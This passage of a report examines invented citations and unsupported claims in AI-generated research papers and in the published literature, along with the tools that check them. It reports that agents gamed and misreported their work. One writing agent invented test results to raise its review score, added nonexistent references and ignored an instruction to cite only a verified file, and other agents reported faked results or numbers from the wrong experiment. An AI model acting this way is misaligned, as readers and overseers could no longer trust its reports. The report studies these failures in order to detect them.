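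1. A program checks every tag by fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same result. The item must exist, and the paper's main score must match the best run. Each earlier result used for comparison must come from the research notes or carry the label "estimated". The program marks each claim as supported, partly supported or unsupported.
2. A language model looks for problems that fixed rules can't detect, such as contradictions, exaggerated conclusions and unfair comparisons.
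3. A model rewrites the plan to fix both sets of problems, and the system repeats the first three steps for up to two rounds. If the share of supported claims stays below a set minimum, the system stops without writing a paper.
4. A model turns the plan into a draft, one section at a time, and again attaches a source to each sentence that contains a number or a citation.
5. A *Claim Verifier* compares each claim in the draft with its source. A model then rewrites or removes the claims that failed.

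The last step is useful even though the draft is based on claims that the system has already checked, because rewording can change a claim, as in the migraine example, or attach it to the wrong source. Suppose the plan contains two correct notes, one that paper A introduced a method and one that paper B found the method to be fast. The draft might read, "A introduced a fast method", and cite only A. Both papers exist, but the sentence credits A with a finding from B. Meng and colleagues list misattributed citations, rounding mistakes and changes of meaning in paraphrase among the errors that enter at this point.

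The Claim Verifier uses a different test for each kind of claim. For a citation, a program first confirms that the work is in the bibliography, and a language model then judges whether the work's abstract supports the sentence that cites it. This checks more than whether the work exists, but a correct statement about a detail in the paper's results could fail because the abstract doesn't mention it.

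To check a number, the program looks for a matching value within three lines of the place given in the tag. In a separate measurement on the 15 finished papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1%) matched the log. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as when the program mistook the size of a chip's memory for a result. However, the test allows a difference of 5%, so a paper could report 91% where the log has 87.3%. A high score was also to be expected because the measurement was done with the Claim Verifier, which the system had already used to correct the drafts.

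The checks missed a false description in one ScientistOne paper, which claims a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" in which a language model guides the search. The submitted code follows fixed rules and never calls a language model. The Claim Verifier reportedly tests statements about methods by comparing their wording with the experiment log, so the false description would pass if the log used the same inflated terms. Meng and colleagues do not establish whether this happened. The method descriptions matched the code in the other 14 ScientistOne papers, compared with 12 of 15 papers for AI-Researcher, the best rival.

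ScientistOne removes all the evidence tags from the finished paper. The paper then looks like any other, but a reader who has only the paper can't see which claims the system checked or what it compared them with.

### Revision can undo an earlier check

Checking references early is not enough if a later stage can change them. While developing Jr. AI Scientist, Miyai and colleagues found that the writing agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes edited the reference file when revising a draft, entering wrong author names and adding papers that did not exist. The file had started with real references, so an earlier check would have found nothing wrong.

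In each round of revision, a model reviewed the draft and listed statements that lacked a citation, which gave the agent a reason to add references. Similarly, when an automated reviewer asked for more tests of the method's components, the agent often invented the results, and the review score improved.

Miyai and colleagues changed the process so that the agent retrieves any new reference from Semantic Scholar. They also had to tell it to use only the verified reference file, because it sometimes created a new file and cited from that. DeepScientist showed that an agent may ignore such an instruction. A program could enforce the instruction by comparing the final bibliography with the verified file and stopping the paper from being produced if any entry is missing from that file. This check takes almost no computing time and works best after the last revision.

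With these changes in place, Miyai and colleagues found no references to nonexistent works in the three finished papers they examined. They had chosen these as the best of 18, six for each of three starting papers, so the result may not apply to the rest. They did find frequent irrelevant citations. The agent used references from the starting paper correctly, but often cited newly added ones in the wrong context. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to the agent having read only summaries based on the abstracts.

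### What automated reviewers miss

Automated reviewers can be good at finding contradictions within a paper. At Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025 for papers with an AI system as first author, one reviewing model detected that the text and a table gave different values for the same statistic. An invented reference rarely causes such a contradiction. It has a plausible title and fits the sentence that cites it, so a reviewer has to look outside the paper to discover that it doesn't exist.

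Review scores are a poor guide to the quality of the references. In the Google audit, an automated reviewer with access to literature searches rated the papers from 1 to 10. ScientistOne had the highest average, 4.5. AI-Researcher came second with 3.4, although almost a tenth of its references were invented. DeepScientist scored 2.5, the same as AI Scientist-v2, which had no invented references. The reviewer may have noticed some of the invented references and given more weight to other qualities, but a designer could not have told from its scores which systems invented references. Miyai and colleagues also found that two of their higher-scoring papers contained more false numbers and claims than the one they selected.

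The organisers of Agents4Science checked references with a separate program instead of leaving this to the reviewing models. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the program extracted the title of every reference, searched the web for it, and flagged the reference as a possible invention if it found no match. Of the 253 complete submissions, 142 (56%) had at least one flagged reference. Some authors had noticed the problem themselves, and one wrote that "a high proportion of references were hallucinated or only loosely related".

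The conference's figure is stronger evidence that many submissions needed a closer look than that 56% of them contained an invented reference. Bianchi and colleagues do not report how many flags people confirmed, and even a fairly accurate program will flag many papers if each has a long bibliography. If the program wrongly flagged 2% of real references, a paper with 20 real references would have a 33% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.98²⁰).

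### Only half of the flags held up

In *YouRA*, Woo, Lee and Huang (2026) measured how reliable such flags are when language models produce them. The YouRA research system stores its hypotheses, experimental results and failures in a shared file, which every stage reads and updates. Before it writes a paper, it records whether the results support, partly support or refute each prediction, or are inconclusive. After drafting, a language model acting as separate reviewers compares the paper with these records.

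In October 2026, Woo and colleagues compared YouRA with AI Scientist-v2 and another system, MLR-Agent. Each system wrote papers on ten machine learning tasks with each of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6), for 90 papers in total. Four other language models then checked the papers for invented or incorrect citations, false descriptions of methods, faked results and mathematical errors. Three people reviewed 270 of these models' flags.

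| Problem flagged | Flags checked | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| False description of the method | 102 | 92 (90%) |
| Faked results | 85 | 64 (75%) |
| Mathematical error | 21 | 15 (71%) |
| Nonexistent citation | 62 | 32 (52%) |

Flags for nonexistent citations were the least reliable. The models had each paper's code and results to compare with its description of the method, but these files don't show whether a cited paper exists. Woo and colleagues do not mention giving the models a library database to search, and without one, a model can easily mistake a recent or obscure paper for an invented one.

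A fourth person rechecked 90 of the flags, covering all four kinds of problem, and agreed with the original human judgment on 69. This person was stricter in 18 of the 21 disagreements, which probably means they rejected a flag that the first person had confirmed. The true share of correct flags may therefore be somewhat lower than the table suggests. People checked only the problems that the models had flagged, so the study did not measure how many invented citations the models missed.

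Woo and colleagues used the confirmed shares to estimate the number of genuine flags for each system.

| System | Total flags | Share confirmed in the sample | Estimated genuine flags | Average overall score, from 1 to 10 (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouRA | 420 | 75.6% | 317 | 4.20, 4.45, 5.05 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 413 | 72.2% | 298 | 3.62, 4.28, 3.88 |
| MLR-Agent | 552 | 77.8% | 429 | 3.10, 3.62, 4.42 |

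YouRA had clearly fewer genuine flags than MLR-Agent, but its difference from AI Scientist-v2 could be due to chance. YouRA also had the highest overall scores with all three models. But the systems had different search tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shared file. The estimates also combine all four kinds of problem, so they do not show which system invented the fewest references.

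The 52% figure is a reason not to let a pipeline delete references automatically because a model flagged them. Removing all 62 flagged citations would have deleted 30 that people had not confirmed as invented. Under the rules described earlier, such a flag should mark a reference as unresolved, not refuted, and prompt a search of a library database. The organisers of Agents4Science took a similar approach, posting a public notice on each affected submission with examples of the doubtful references, which the authors could check.

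## How far have invented citations spread in the published literature?

Invented references have also reached ordinary journals and conferences, where people write the papers, often with a chatbot's help. Two audits from May 2026, each covering about 2.5 million papers, found that such references began rising steeply in mid-2024. Their estimates of the references' frequency differ by a factor of about 20, even for the same archive, because the audits counted different things.

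### An estimate from 111 million references

For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references from four archives. arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN hold *preprints*, which are papers posted online before peer review, and PubMed Central holds biomedical journal articles.

A program looked up every title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of them. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works, and the program retried garbled titles. These two steps reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. The final pool consisted of the references that still had no match after a last search in Google Scholar.

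Nobody could tell which references in this pool a model had invented. Some references had no match long before chatbots existed, because authors mistype details and databases miss real works. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the rate before ChatGPT as the normal level of error and counted only the excess. If 100 of every 10,000 references had no match in 2022 and 140 had none in 2025, the estimate would be 40 invented references per 10,000.

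| Archive | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The widely quoted total of 146,932 invented references in 2025 is a projection that assumes the trends up to August lasted until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where the audit covered a random tenth of the papers and evidently scaled up the result.

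The method depends on the normal error rate staying the same, as it did from 2020 to late 2022. But databases have had years to add the works cited in a 2020 paper and only months to add the newest works cited in a 2025 paper, so some of the excess may be real papers that the databases did not yet list.

Other features of the method lower the estimate. The program compared only titles, so a real title with invented authors passed. It also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. "Education governance and datafication", the paper that Williamson never wrote, would probably have passed as real. Zhao and colleagues think their total is very likely a lower bound, which is plausible but not certain.

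### Where invented references concentrate

The rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Across arXiv's subfields, invented references were more common where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing. The correlation was 0.44, so differences in apparent AI use account for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. This is consistent with AI being a major cause, but there may be others.

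Less experienced authors were more likely to cite works that do not exist. On arXiv, last-listed authors whose papers contained invented citations had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than comparable authors, and in PubMed Central 27% fewer. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented citations than large teams. Real researchers named in invented references tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. A model that picks the most likely name for a topic would produce this pattern.

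Most affected papers contain only a few doubtful references among many good ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Rejecting the worst papers would therefore leave most of the problem. In small collections, however, a few papers can contain most of the fabrications. Of the 13 probable fabrications that *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* found in 50 AI surveys, 11 were in two papers.

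### How much do moderators and reviewers remove?

arXiv's moderators screen papers before they appear but do not systematically check references. In 30,981 manuscripts that they rejected, the estimated rate of invented references reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators thus stop some invented references by rejecting papers that have other faults. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references pass moderation. This may have changed since arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output, as Tay reports.

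Journals remove even fewer hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Authors may have removed some of the others themselves while revising. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had the lowest rate and the least influential tenth had the highest, but among the journals in between, the rate was not clearly related to influence.

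A survey in *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) suggests why so many invented citations are published. It collected usable answers from 94 researchers. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Among all respondents, 41.5% admitted pasting reference data into their papers without checking it. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

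These figures are rough. With only 30 reviewers, the true share who do not check thoroughly could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%, even if the sample were random. It was not random, because respondents were recruited through social media posts and emails. They may also have exaggerated how careful they are, since 86.7% reported high rates of checking. The survey is still good evidence that many papers are published without anyone looking up every reference.

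### The rise in biomedical papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led the second audit, *Fabricated citations*, which appeared as a letter in *The Lancet*. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, a program examined papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

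| Period | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | Papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 4 | 1 in 2,828 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 51.3 | Not given (1 in 458 for all of 2025) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 56.9 | 1 in 277 |

One column counts papers with fabricated references, and the other counts the references themselves. One in 277 is about 36 papers per 10,000, and these contained 56.9 fabricated references, or roughly 1.6 each.

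Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that 91% of affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. In one extreme case, 18 of a paper's 30 references were fake. The rate of fabrication was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because clinical guidelines often rely on reviews. However, reviews tend to have longer reference lists, so the rate per reference may differ less.

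At the time of the audit, publishers had corrected or retracted only about 45 of the affected papers and had taken no action on the other 98.4%. The rate was highest in the newest papers, so many publishers had had little time to act, and some probably did not know about the problem.

*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary that PNAS published in September 2025 and retracted ten months later, in July 2026. The commentary's authors had a list of PubMed identifiers, the database's index numbers for papers, and asked Microsoft Copilot to turn them into formatted references. Most of the references matched nothing in public databases. The authors had presumably meant to cite real papers, so some references counted as fabricated in an audit may be corrupted versions of genuine ones.

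Topaz and colleagues could not determine what caused the rise. Possible causes include careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and *paper mills* (businesses that sell ready-made papers). These overlap, since a paper mill can use a chatbot. Topaz named another possible cause, changes in journals' indexing and review practices, in an interview with 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*.

The timing of the rise suggests that AI caused it but does not prove it. Topaz told 林 that biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers written with AI would have begun to appear in large numbers in mid-2024. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a delay of 200 days would put the rise in 2023, when the rate of invented citations was flat. Zhao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the rise came later because AI tools that search for sources and compile references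 came later.

### Comparing the two audits

Both audits covered PubMed Central, but their definitions differ.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References tested | All academic references with a readable title | Only those with a PubMed identifier |
| What counts | The excess of unmatched titles over the earlier level | A reference that does not fit its identifier and is absent from four databases |
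| Type of result | An estimate for a whole archive | A count of individual references |
| PubMed Central in 2025 | 0.27% of references (August) | 51.3 per 10,000 papers (last quarter) |

To compare the rates, both have to refer to the same unit. Topaz and colleagues tested 97.1 million references in 2.47 million papers, an average of 39.3 per paper. Their rate for late 2025 is therefore

51.3 / (10,000 × 39.3) = 0.013%

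or 1.3 per 10,000 tested references. The other audit's rate is 27 per 10,000, about 20 times as high.

The Lancet audit tested only references with a PubMed identifier, which probably explains much of this gap, because references invented by a model often lack one. It also required stronger evidence before counting a reference as fabricated, which reduces false positives but misses doubtful cases. The additional references flagged by the other audit may include some real works. The true rate for PubMed Central could well lie between the two figures, but the audits do not narrow it further.

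The two audits agree much more closely on the trend, and both place the sharpest increase in mid-2024. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) also compares them and notes that neither proves that a language model wrote any particular reference. Neither audit measured unsupported citations, which may be more common.

### Counts checked by hand

Xu and colleagues examined fewer papers but checked the doubtful references by hand. Their program flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references in papers from eight machine learning and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the flagged references. They could not trace 603 to any work, and they found another 136 that cited a real work but had serious errors in its details. These references appeared in 604 papers, 1.07% of the total.

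Many of these errors have nothing to do with AI. One security paper from 2022, written before ChatGPT existed, attributes a paper called "Heimdallr" to a 2021 conference where it did not appear. From 2020 to 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had an invalid reference, and in 2025 the share rose to 1.61%. At the old rate, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have had one, rather than about 235. The recent increase therefore accounts for about 105 of the 604 affected papers, or one in six.

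Other counts suggest that the rise continued. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented citations at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent, EMNLP 2025. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at ACL 2026, another conference in this field, found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education, counted 3 invented references at one conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026. These are counts, not rates, so part of the increase may come from larger conferences and closer checking.

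### What does repetition prove?

The same false reference can appear in many papers even if no author copied it from another. In the most repeated case in Xu and colleagues' collection, sixteen papers cite *AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift*. The work is real, but its title is *AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty*. The "cite" button on OpenReview, a website for peer review, supplies the wrong title, so the error could have entered each paper independently.

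The case has itself become an example of laundering. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes software for checking manuscripts, cites it as "the same fabricated citation in 16 independent papers", although the original error was in a title and no new evidence had shown that the work was invented.

A made-up reference in a shared source can mislead many people. Elsevier's instructions for authors used one to show the correct format, and in October 2017 *The mystery of the phantom reference* counted 398 citations of it in Web of Science, a large citation database.

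Two people can also receive the same invented reference from separate conversations with a model. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models the same requests repeatedly and calculated

stability = 1 − (number of different titles / total number of references)

A score of 0 means that no title recurred. The average score ranged from 0.007 for Phi-4 to 0.226 for DeepSeek for invented references, and from 0.191 to 0.577 for real ones. Most models thus rarely invented the same title twice, but so many people ask chatbots for references that even a low rate will produce some repeats.

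Small details such as page numbers can help distinguish copying from separate invention, because two invented references may well share a likely title but would hardly ever share page numbers. When Williamson searched for his nonexistent paper, he found the same title with a coauthor, Nelli Piattoeva, and in a different journal. This suggests that models produced the reference more than once, although a model could also have found the title online and made up the rest. The study of this reference mentioned earlier drew on 137 papers and, according to a summary by Zhuanzhi AI, found duplication in nearly 30% of cases, so both copying and separate invention may have played a part.

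Some papers that cite the reference are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Tay thinks people may have created the reference by mistake, but warns that these papers come from poor-quality sources and may have the wrong dates.

### How a false reference can come back as a real one

Once a false reference is in print, search tools can make it look genuine. When Google Scholar finds a reference that matches no document, it sometimes creates a record for the missing work, labelled as a citation. These records are useful for real works that are not online, but an invented work can get one too, and every paper that cites it adds to its citation count. By late 2025, according to Tay, the paper attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva had 43 citations.

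A person who finds this record may assume the paper exists and cite it. A language model usually can't read Google Scholar, which blocks automated visits, but it can find the papers and web pages that cite the invented paper. Each new citation then makes the paper look more real to whoever searches for it next. Researchers have measured only some steps of this loop.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
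| Journals and archives publish invented references | Measured in several audits |
| Google Scholar lists works that exist only as references | Measured, with a steep rise since 2024 |
| A model accepts a citing page as proof that a work exists | Seen in individual tests, at an unknown rate |
| Authors cite the false reference again | Seen in particular cases, but often without evidence of where they found it |
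| New models learn false references in training and repeat them | Inferred |

Zhao and colleagues found the same rise in all four archives. Some of the entries may be real works that are hard to find, but that would not easily explain such a sudden rise.

The evidence for the third step is a test by Tay, who asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the nonexistent paper. The response stated that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that had cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the reference as false because it found a social media post about the problem. Public corrections can therefore interrupt the loop if a search finds them. A pipeline can also avoid this mistake by requiring a record of the work itself instead of a page that mentions it. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear not to create records for works known only from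 references, so they are safer for this purpose.

Xu and colleagues traced one clear case of later papers copying a citation error from an earlier one, but the cited work was real and only the citation details were wrong. Topaz told Columbia Nursing that other papers already cite some of the fake references, but gave no number. Nobody has measured how many repeated citations come from copying, web searches or new inventions.

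The last step, in which future models learn false references from the papers in their training data, is the most uncertain. Zhao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues warn that this will happen. Tay doubts it because each false reference makes up a tiny part of that data. Naser's finding that models mostly remember highly cited papers supports this doubt, since even the well-known Williamson reference had only 43 citations. A direct test would compare how often models produce known false references with how often they produce equally plausible ones that have never appeared in print.

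## How far can a "verified" label be trusted?

Authors, journals and pipelines could catch many invented references by looking up each one before publication. How far readers can trust the resulting "verified" label depends on what the check covered and how often the checker makes mistakes.

### Four levels of checking a citation

A citation can pass or fail at four levels:

1. The cited work exists.
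2. Its details, such as the authors, title and year, are right.
3. The work supports the sentence that cites it.
4. The work's own evidence is sound.

Suppose a draft about the made-up migraine drug states, "The drug halves the number of migraine attacks," and cites a trial.

| Level | What a check would find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The work exists | A library database has a record of the paper | Pass |
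| The details are right | The authors, title and year match the record | Pass |
| The work supports the sentence | The paper reports that attacks halved in 40% of patients, not on average | Fail |
| The work's evidence is sound | The trial had no placebo group, so patients might have improved without the drug | Fail |

A pipeline that stops after the first level can truthfully print "All 40 references verified" at the end of the draft. A doctor who reads this will probably conclude that a sound trial showed that the drug halves attacks, although nobody has opened the paper. Another model may make the same mistake, since later stages tend to follow labels even when the labels are wrong.

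Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how much results can differ between the levels. They had 14 models write research reports with links to web pages. A program tested whether each link opened, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 proprietary models, 94% to 100% of the links worked and 81% to 96% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

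When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search more by raising its tool-call limit from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, while scores for links and relevance stayed above 95%. A check that tested only links and relevance would have missed the decline.

The support figures may be too low. If a passage had a single citation at the end, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may have been for only some of them. Some of the difference between models could therefore come from where they place their citations.

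The levels also need separate instructions. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that judge models disagreed about relevance most often when a page was on the right topic but had the facts wrong. The relevance instructions also covered whether the page supported the claim, which mixed two levels in one question.

### CiteAudit: does the work exist, and are its details right?

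Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, describe a checker for the first two levels. It works through a paper's references as follows:

1. A model reads the PDF and extracts each reference's title, authors, venue, year and identifier.
2. A program compares the reference with a store of references that have already passed. If the similarity is above 0.92, the reference passes without a search.
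3. Otherwise, the program searches the web, and a language model compares the reference with the results.
4. If that comparison fails, the program searches scholarly databases and the model judges again. A second failure earns the label "Fake".

The judging model must match titles word for word, except for details such as punctuation. This is much stricter than PaperOrchestra's similarity score. The model must also reject a search result that only repeats the reference in another paper's bibliography, so the many papers that cite Williamson's nonexistent article would not count as proof that it exists.

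The second step is riskier. A fake reference whose title differs by one word from a stored one could be similar enough to pass, and the strict rules would never apply to it.

Shi and colleagues tested the checker on references they had deliberately altered and on references from real manuscripts. The fakes in both sets include real works cited with seriously wrong details, so "Fake" does not always mean the work does not exist.

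| Checker | Altered set: fakes caught | Altered set: real references flagged | Manuscripts: fakes caught | Manuscripts: real references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |

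CiteAudit did best on the manuscripts, where it caught 444 of 467 fakes and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 real references, so 74.9% of its flags were correct. The general-purpose models were at a disadvantage because they did not reliably search even when told to.

Shi and colleagues argue that the altered references are a good substitute for references from manuscripts, because GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught the same share of fakes in both sets. But that comparison leaves out false alarms. GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the real references from manuscripts and none of those in the altered set, so testing it only on the altered set would not have revealed the problem. The results may also overstate every checker's accuracy, because Shi and colleagues excluded references whose status they could not agree on.

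### sciwrite-lint: attempting all four levels

*sciwrite-lint* tries to check more, and runs on the author's own computer. It looks up each reference in public databases, compares the details, and searches a list of about 60,000 retracted papers. It then downloads the cited papers that are freely available, finds the passages closest to each claim, and uses a small language model, Qwen3 8B, to judge whether those passages support the claim.

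For the fourth level, the program looks for contradictions within each cited paper and checks whether the works in that paper's bibliography exist. Failures are useful warning signs, but a trial without a placebo group can pass both checks. The program also skips the consistency checks for documents longer than about 50 pages and gives them the full consistency score of 1.0, the same as a paper that passed every check.

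The program's most prominent accuracy figure, a recall of 98.5%, is for a much simpler task. Its developer inserted 68 errors into papers, and the program found 67. The inserted errors were 38 citations with no entry in the reference list and 30 broken references to figures, sections and the like. Finding these errors requires no outside source. The last stage in the four-stage example made the same kind of check and passed the invented Williamson reference.

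Its findings on real papers were much less reliable. Claude Sonnet reviewed 379 of the program's top findings and judged 14% to be true and 60% false, with the rest uncertain. Most of the findings were references the program could not locate, often because they came from PDFs and had no identifier. The developer has since replaced the simple title search with a method that also compares authors, years and venues. This should help, but the 60% figure predates the change. The evaluation on real papers gives no separate accuracy figure for claim support, the check readers would most want to rely on.

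### Why the same flag can mean different things

Even a good checker can produce mostly false alarms if fabricated references are rare. Suppose a checker catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. The table shows its results for 100,000 references at two rates of fabrication.

| | 0.5% are fabricated | 20% are fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated and flagged | 475 | 19,000 |
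| Fabricated but passed | 25 | 1,000 |
| Real but flagged | 1,990 | 1,600 |
| Real and passed | 97,510 | 78,400 |
| Share of flags that are right | 19% | 92% |
| Share of passed references that are fabricated | 0.03% | 1.3% |

In general, if b is the share of references that are fabricated, c the share of these that the checker catches, and f the share of real references that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

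The lower rate is close to the estimates for arXiv and PubMed Central, and the higher one is close to DeepScientist's rate when it cited from memory. If a journal used this checker on ordinary submissions and treated every flag as proof of fabrication, it would be wrong four times out of five. A developer checking DeepScientist's papers could trust the flags much more, but should trust the references that passed less.

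CiteAudit's 74.9% precision has the same limitation, because fakes made up 14% of the manuscript set. If fakes made up only 0.5% and the error rates stayed the same, about 8% of its flags would be right.

A second check can remove most false flags if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. In the 0.5% case, running another checker with the same error rates on the 2,465 flagged references would leave about 451 correct flags and 40 false ones, so 92% of the remaining flags would be correct. But a thesis that is missing from one database is often missing from the next, so a second database search would remove fewer false flags. Asking the publisher or the supposed author would be a more independent check. The unconfirmed flags in the YouRA study are another reason to take this extra step before deleting a reference.

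### An audit that mostly found its own errors

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* shows that a count can be badly wrong when fabrication is rare. In January 2026, its author, H. Kemal İlter, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of language model research led to no digital object. A reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's breakdown of errors, and İlter re-examined the data.

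The program read the references from PDFs, which often lose the spaces between words. When an identifier ran into the next word, the program looked up the combined text, found nothing and recorded the identifier as invented. It also treated fragments that were probably pieces of tables and captions as citations. It extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, though the study reported results for all 50.

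İlter repeated the audit with the authors' original source files and traced the 939 citations that were labeled phantoms in the first version. He found that 731 matched an entry in a bibliography, 208 matched nothing, and none was a fabricated reference.

The new audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check, a rate of 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). The first audit's rate was about 120 times as high, and it had wrongly labeled hundreds of real works as fabricated. It also missed nine of the 13 fabrications because it had extracted nothing from the papers that contained them.

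Even the better program needed human help to find the fabrications. Its first pass produced 49 candidates, but only five were fabricated. The other eight fabrications were among the partial matches, because their titles resembled those of real works. One cited the real paper *Self-Refine* with its correct arXiv identifier, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title, so a check of the identifier alone would have confirmed it.

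The new rate could be somewhat too low. The program accepted 8,645 references automatically, mainly by comparing titles, so a reference with a correct title but invented authors could have passed. İlter manually reviewed only the references that failed, with help from Claude, and nobody independently repeated that review. Still, the four unresolved references could raise the rate only to 0.19%.

As part of the correction, the program now separates "not found" from "not checked". If a database does not respond, the program no longer treats that as evidence that a work is missing.

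### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A similar difference between existence and support arises when AI agents report their own results. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems. An automated judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity, and people often call such failures fabrication.

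To test that description, Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared 211 reported results with the agents' files. They traced 158 to the right source but could not trace the other 53. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, and six were missing. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they found that about 81% of the untraceable numbers belonged to something else. The sample deliberately included many easily traced numbers, so 53 of 211 is not an estimate of how often agents misreport results.

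In one paper, an agent reported a standard deviation as an error rate. In another, the figure for the extra operations a quantum circuit needed was 1.57, but the only match was a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

A program that only looks for the number somewhere in the files will accept nearly all such mistakes. It accepted 50 of the 53 untraceable numbers. The stricter checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built makes two further tests:

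1. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. A label such as "half_chain_entropy_bits" fits a sentence about half-chain entropy.
2. It repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers. The reported number must score higher than all of them, which makes a chance match less likely.

The strict checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of these were right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the paper's text and the three best matches from the files. This model verifier found far more of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 from the wrong source. The table covers the 129 results, 94 of them traceable, that the researchers had not used to tune any method.

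| Method | Numbers accepted | Correctly accepted | Share of traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Strict checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Model verifier | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Strict checker and model verifier agree | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

When both the model and the strict checker had to accept an answer, one of the 52 accepted answers was wrong. This rule accepted 40 fewer correct answers than the model alone. It lost no correct answers compared with the strict checker alone, because the model rejected five of the checker's six mistakes and kept every correct answer. The sample is small, so the true share of accepted answers that are correct could be as low as 90%.

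Most of the numbers that the strict checker left uncertified were traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would have rejected more good numbers than bad ones. A pipeline could certify the numbers that both methods agree on and send the rest to a person as unresolved.

The benchmark's own integrity score covered much less than its name suggests. The judge gave papers by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol about the same average score, but the strict checker certified 14% of the numbers in the Opus papers and 63% in the Sol papers. The judge applied an average of only about 2.4 criteria per paper to tracing numbers, so it may have checked mainly headline results, which Opus usually reported correctly, though Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis. The verdict also depended on which model was the judge. On 30 of the papers, the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed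 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12.

A certified number comes from the experiment the paper describes, but the experiment may still be flawed. Certification therefore corresponds to the third level of checking, not the fourth.

### Does it help to use a different model as the checker?

The self-licensing theorem treats any two language models as equivalent, but experiments can measure how much their errors overlap.

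For two models that judge the same false claims, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that each accepts and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

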